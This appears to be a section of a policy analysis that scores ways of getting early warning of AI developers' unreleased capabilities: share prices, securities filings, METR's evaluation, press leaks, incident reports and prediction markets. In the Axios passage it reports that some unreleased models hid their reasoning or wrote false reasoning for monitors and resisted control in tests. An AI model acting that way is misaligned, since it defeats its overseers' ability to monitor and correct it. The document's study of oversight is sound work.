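The most direct way to bet on a developer's secrets is to buy or sell its shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three days after its staff had the Riemann proof and a day before Alpöge released it.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Offered at $83, opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Listing |
| 20 November | About $86 in the late morning | Riemann proof released |
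| 24 November | Low of $76, then just above $79 | Axios reports employees' fears |
| 30 November | Up to $107 | Rumours of an encryption breakthrough |
| 3 December | Closed at $119.68 | US agencies have played down the threat to encryption |

Anthropic's shares fell about 11% on the day of the famous mathematical proof. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) links the fall to weakness across technology shares and does not mention the proof. The Nasdaq 100 index lost 4.6% that day, according to *Will Rhind on the Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Anthropic's slide had also begun before the exchange opened for normal trading, since *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) is time-stamped 8:06 a.m. Eastern.

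The next trading day, Monday 23 November, was a better test, because the Lean community had certified the proof over the weekend. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 rose 5.8% while Anthropic's shares fell again. On Tuesday the shares dropped below their offer price. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) blamed an overpriced offering and worries about data-centre spending.

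The proof may still have raised the company's value. An event study like Alchian's compares a share's return with its normal behaviour, but Anthropic's shares had only one day of history. If investors thought the proof made a $1.5 trillion company worth 2% more, nobody could have distinguished that $30 billion gain from daily swings of 10%. Someone who learned of the proof early and bought at Thursday's close would have been down about 19% by Tuesday afternoon, losing money despite being right about the mathematics, as the engineer did in the Olympiad example.

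The shares moved much more on a rumour, rising 36% in the five days to 30 November while people online speculated that an AI lab had found a way to break widely used encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, notes that Reuters then reported a planned Anthropic announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, put the gain at 34% on 2 December. The Nasdaq 100 had risen only about 3% since 23 November, so a general recovery explains little of the gain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that posed no immediate threat.

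This is the clearest case of an AI developer's share price moving before official confirmation, by about a week. But the rumours were also public, and an agency would have learned more from reading them than from the share price. They conflicted on the main question of which encryption was at risk. Wired thought the finding probably concerned lattice-based codes, which would matter only in a world with powerful quantum computers, while others feared for the encryption people use today. The 36% rise could not show which view was right. Tangermann suggests that publicity alone was enough to revive the shares.

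Investors also bid the price up. They value a capability by what the company can earn from it, and a dangerous capability may be very profitable. If they had expected regulators to block the model, the same discovery could have pushed the shares down. An agency would have to watch for large moves in both directions, and Anthropic's share price made several in two weeks.

### What a listing requires of the company and its staff

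US law requires a listed company to report certain events, including bankruptcy and serious cyberattacks, within four business days. A new AI capability is not on the list, and companies have no general duty to announce every important discovery at once. Nasdaq's rules go further and require prompt disclosure of information likely to affect the share price, but they let a company wait if it can keep the matter confidential and early disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim. A developer could often use that exception for an unfinished model.

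The law is stricter when a company does speak. Anthropic's statements to investors must not be misleading, and if an executive privately gives investors or analysts important news, the company has to make it public. It can also be liable for important omissions from the documents it used to sell its shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, knew about the Riemann proof before the listing, but withholding good news hardly cheats buyers. Hiding a capability that might stop a model's release would be more serious, because buyers would pay too much for their shares.

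Staff may not trade Anthropic's shares on important non-public information or pass it to others who will trade on it. Directors and senior officers must publish their trades within two business days and may not sell the shares short. The ban on insider trading can extend to other companies' shares. In 2024 a jury found a drug company employee, Matthew Panuwat, liable for insider trading after he used news about his employer to buy options in a competitor. An Anthropic researcher who bet against a security company's shares before a hacking result came out could face a similar claim.

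Lock-up agreements, which stop early shareholders from selling for a period after a listing, restrict staff further. Moadel expects their expiry to affect the price. Until then, an employee who fears that the company's best model can never be released can't sell her shares. Afterwards, she might have to stay out of the market because of what she knows. The share price therefore depends on insiders who break the rules and outsiders who work things out for themselves.

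### METR, a securities filing and Axios

During the same month, three documents gave the public far more information about Anthropic's unreleased models than its shares did.

The most detailed warning came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research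 accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

Readers could not check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

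METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Outsiders who had only the public version could not have known how close the company's estimate was to two.

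The warning was slow, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. This assessment became public almost four months later.

Some of the answer had been public for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and that data released with another model implied about 1.7 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a prediction market had existed, well-informed outsiders like him would probably have priced a doubling as unlikely.

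Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's report that the company had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic agreed that it had, in an amended version of the document it filed before selling shares. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Companies can be held legally liable for false statements in such documents, but the admission came five days after METR's estimate and added little evidence to it. The timing also depended on the company's decision to sell shares that month, and a private developer would have had no such document to amend.

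On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found hard or impossible to control in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

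Reporters can compare sources and ask the companies to respond, so their reports are harder to fake than a single rumour. But none of the sources gave test results that an agency could check, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Some warnings were also on the record. Mills quotes a September post in which the head of Anthropic's alignment research wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

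No prediction market is known to have moved before METR's estimate, the filing or the Axios report. Insiders may have had nothing to trade, since no contract is known to have covered the speed of Anthropic's research, its safety threshold or its employees' fears. A release contract could have reflected some of those fears, but no relevant prices from those weeks are known. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when the METR estimate and the filing came out. They fell in the days before the Axios report, but the analysts' explanations account for the fall without a leak.

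### Reports and whistleblowers under current law

Legislators have begun to make developers share some of this information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover dangerous models that are never released, which release contracts miss.

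The developer writes those summaries, though, and the state keeps them confidential. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the company in the earlier example, with a model worth $5 million a day, would earn back in about five hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which has had the power to fine them since August 2026. These reports usually come after harm has occurred, so they are a poor source of early warning about a capability that nobody has misused yet.

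California's law also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but only if their work involves managing the risk of critical incidents. It does not protect them for talking to reporters. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with broader coverage, but it is not known to have become law.

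When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff gained the federal protection given to employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million. If a developer hid a dangerous capability from investors and paid a $20 million penalty, the informant would receive $2 million to $6 million. The researcher who would lose $2.4 million if she were caught betting could earn about that much legally, with protection against dismissal. But the payment might take years, and she could claim nothing if the developer had disclosed the danger honestly or had no outside investors to mislead.

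### Scoring the routes

The scores below are judgements based on these cases. Lead time is the time between a warning and public confirmation by the developer or government, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Route | Lead time | Detail | Resistance to deception | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's shares | About two months before the lithium test | Low | High, if orders are real | Not needed |
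| Developer's shares | None for the proof, about a week for encryption | Very low | Medium, since rumours move them | Not needed after listing |
| Securities filing | None | Medium | High | Company chooses the wording |
| Outside evaluator | Almost four months after the July models | High, before redactions | High | Needed |
| Leak to reporters | Unknown, because the models remain secret | Medium | Medium | Not needed |
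| Mandatory incident report | Up to 15 days after an incident in California | High | Medium, since the developer writes it | Not needed |
| Prediction market | At most 40 hours for OpenAI's browser | Very low | Low in small markets | Not needed to trade, often needed to settle |

When a developer wants attention, its voluntary announcements can give better warning than any of these sources. One example is the August result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the points in a certain set lie on a single line. Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which gave attentive outsiders three months' notice. A developer can't be relied on to be as open about a capability that would embarrass it.

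### Do markets add anything?

The best argument for prediction markets is that they don't need a developer's permission. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to spend eleven weeks there, and most of its best evidence stayed secret at the company's insistence. Another developer could refuse access altogether. Such control can also hide a company's doubts. Employees who had read the private version of Anthropic's August report knew for months that the public wording expressed more confidence than the company had.

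That summer, an exchange could have listed a contract on whether an outside evaluator would estimate a doubling by the end of the year. If outsiders had priced Yes at 10 cents and an employee thought the chance was 50%, she could have bought Yes at a large expected profit. Outsiders would then have seen the price rise and had a reason to question the August wording. A price also changes every day, whereas METR's estimate describes one period and the Axios report gives no probability.

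But that contract would have needed Anthropic's permission, because METR could not have made the estimate without access. The company could have made Yes shares worthless by cancelling the visit or redacting the result. Settling the contract on a regulator's inspection would avoid this problem, but an agency with the power to inspect would have little need for the market, as with the trusted judge in the Olympiad case.

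The Axios report is the strongest evidence that markets would add little. More than two dozen people described what worried them about secret models, apparently without payment, while only one AI company employee is publicly known to have lost a job over prediction-market bets. People who are frightened by a model have a reason to talk even if they can't bet on it or profit from it. They also risk their jobs, but they leave no trades to trace, and they can explain what is wrong.

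A market price could help show how common a view is among insiders, which is hard to tell from leaks. Mills reports that insiders disagree about whether the problem is fixable, but the article's two dozen sources are a small group compared with the staff of two large companies, and a reader can't tell how common each view is. The big exchanges bar employees from such bets, so an internal market or an anonymous poll would be the better way to find out.

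Evaluators also cost less where developers give them access. METR's team did about 27 person-weeks of work, which would cost a little over $200,000 at a salary of $400,000 a year. A sponsor would have to risk more, roughly $300,000, on a single contract large enough to tempt the researcher. METR's team also examined dozens of questions and could explain its answers. A sponsor should therefore spend first on access for evaluators, and consider a public market for developers that refuse it, provided that some outside event can settle the contract.
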